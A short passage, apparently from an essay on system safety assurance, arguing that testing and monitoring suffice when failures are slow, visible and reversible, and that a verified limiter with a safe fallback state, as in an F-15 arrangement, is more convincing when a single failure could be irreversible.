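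Testing and monitoring are therefore a reasonable basis for using a system if its failures develop slowly, are visible and can be reversed. If a single failure could be irreversible, the F-15 arrangement is more convincing, because the engineers had to verify only a small, fixed limiter and a conventional controller. That arrangement works only if engineers can define the dangerous behaviour as a limit and the system has a safe state to return to. Otherwise, they can only freeze the system or not use it for that task.
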